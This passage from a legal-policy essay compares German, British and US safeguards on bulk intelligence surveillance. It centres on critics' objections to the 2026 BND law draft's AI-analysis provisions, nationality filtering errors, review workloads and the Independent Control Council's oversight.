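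The July draft of the BND law had two sections on AI analysis. Schantz called them surprisingly simple for systems that learn from data and may even assess how dangerous someone is. They contained no robust rules on managing AI and no requirements for the quality of the data or the training material, and they did not provide for review by the Independent Control Council. The court had said in 2020 that Parliament might have to regulate algorithms so that independent overseers could review their use. Parliament may have changed some of this before the vote.

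Buchheim and Harnisch (2026), in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, criticised the AI provisions again after the vote. They argue that lawmakers treated the sense of urgency about security as a "magic formula" that excused them from the usual requirements for responsible state decisions. They also find it hard to understand why the law restrains the two agencies' use of AI differently, when the domestic agency deserves the stricter control. That criticism seems right if the main danger is a government using a model against its own critics, because the BfV monitors people inside Germany.

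Other parts of the draft would also have weakened the separation between foreign and domestic surveillance. Schantz doubted that the constitution allowed the BND to pass unfiltered data to the German military and foreign agencies, or to gain wider access to some domestic communications. In the earlier example, passing on unfiltered data could give the recipient all 20 million messages with a German connection, instead of the 400,000 that the filter missed.

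The power to disable servers creates a further difficulty, because the court had accepted bulk interception partly on the ground that the BND generally could not act on what it found. Schantz warns that the draft gave the BND operational powers for the first time and let AI decide whether a cyberattack was taking place, choose a response and carry it out. If the software made a mistake and the BND disabled the wrong server, its owner would be harmed even if nobody had read a message. The government can reply that a fast attack may leave no time for a person to decide, but that better justifies blocking the attack than damaging a machine abroad.

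### What protecting everyone changes

Errors about nationality are less serious when everyone has some protection. If a German filter wrongly classes a Munich teacher's email as foreign, the constitutional limits on purpose, sharing and storage still apply to it, whether or not a model has identified her. Some U.S. safeguards also cover foreigners, but they come from an executive order that a president can withdraw.

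The line between foreign and domestic still matters in Germany, because the BND must remove domestic messages and may not target Germans through strategic surveillance. The teacher loses these extra protections whenever the filter fails to identify her as someone they cover. Rights that apply to everyone limit this loss, but they don't reduce the filter's errors.

They also don't keep foreign intelligence powers out of domestic life. A government could argue that a method is acceptable at home because a court has approved it for foreigners, who have the same basic right. The German court guarded against this by ruling that bulk interception without specific grounds is never allowed for purely domestic communications. Criticism of the 2026 draft suggests that this limit is under pressure.

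The extra checks also take time. The German court required prior review for the roughly 5% of search terms that target individuals whom the authorities may want to act against. If 5% of the 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025 were in that category, a similar rule would require about 17,500 reviews. At half an hour each, they would take one reviewer a little over four working years. A court with enough staff could manage that, and it is far less work than considering a traditional FISA application for every target.

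A less visible drawback of stricter rules is dependence on allies. Warken's complaint about relying on partners suggests that an agency under such rules may accept intelligence that other countries collected under looser ones. The court allowed such cooperation but required checks on shared search terms and data. If a partner used a language model to find the messages, the BND might receive a useful report without being able to tell how many Germans' information the model had processed.

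### The tests in Britain and Germany

In Britain, the rules on selection apply when a model chooses which messages an analyst will read, but the separate warrant for people in the British Islands is needed only if the search criteria refer to an individual. In Germany, a machine's search for intelligence already counts as an interference with privacy, and domestic messages are supposed to be filtered out before anyone analyses the rest. German law therefore gives stronger protection against searches that don't refer to an individual, as long as the filter works.

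British law does not limit how many people's messages GCHQ may intercept or rank. Germany has a limit on volume, but if Schantz is right about how volume is measured, the limit would rarely constrain the BND.

British judicial commissioners approve bulk warrants in advance and inspectors check how the agencies use them, although the MI5 case shows how long a fault can stay hidden. The German court demanded continual oversight with full access to the surveillance process, the strongest requirement of the three countries. Whether that oversight extends to the BND's models depends on the Independent Control Council, which is taking over supervision from the data protection commissioner. Schantz regrets the change because the council lacks technical expertise.
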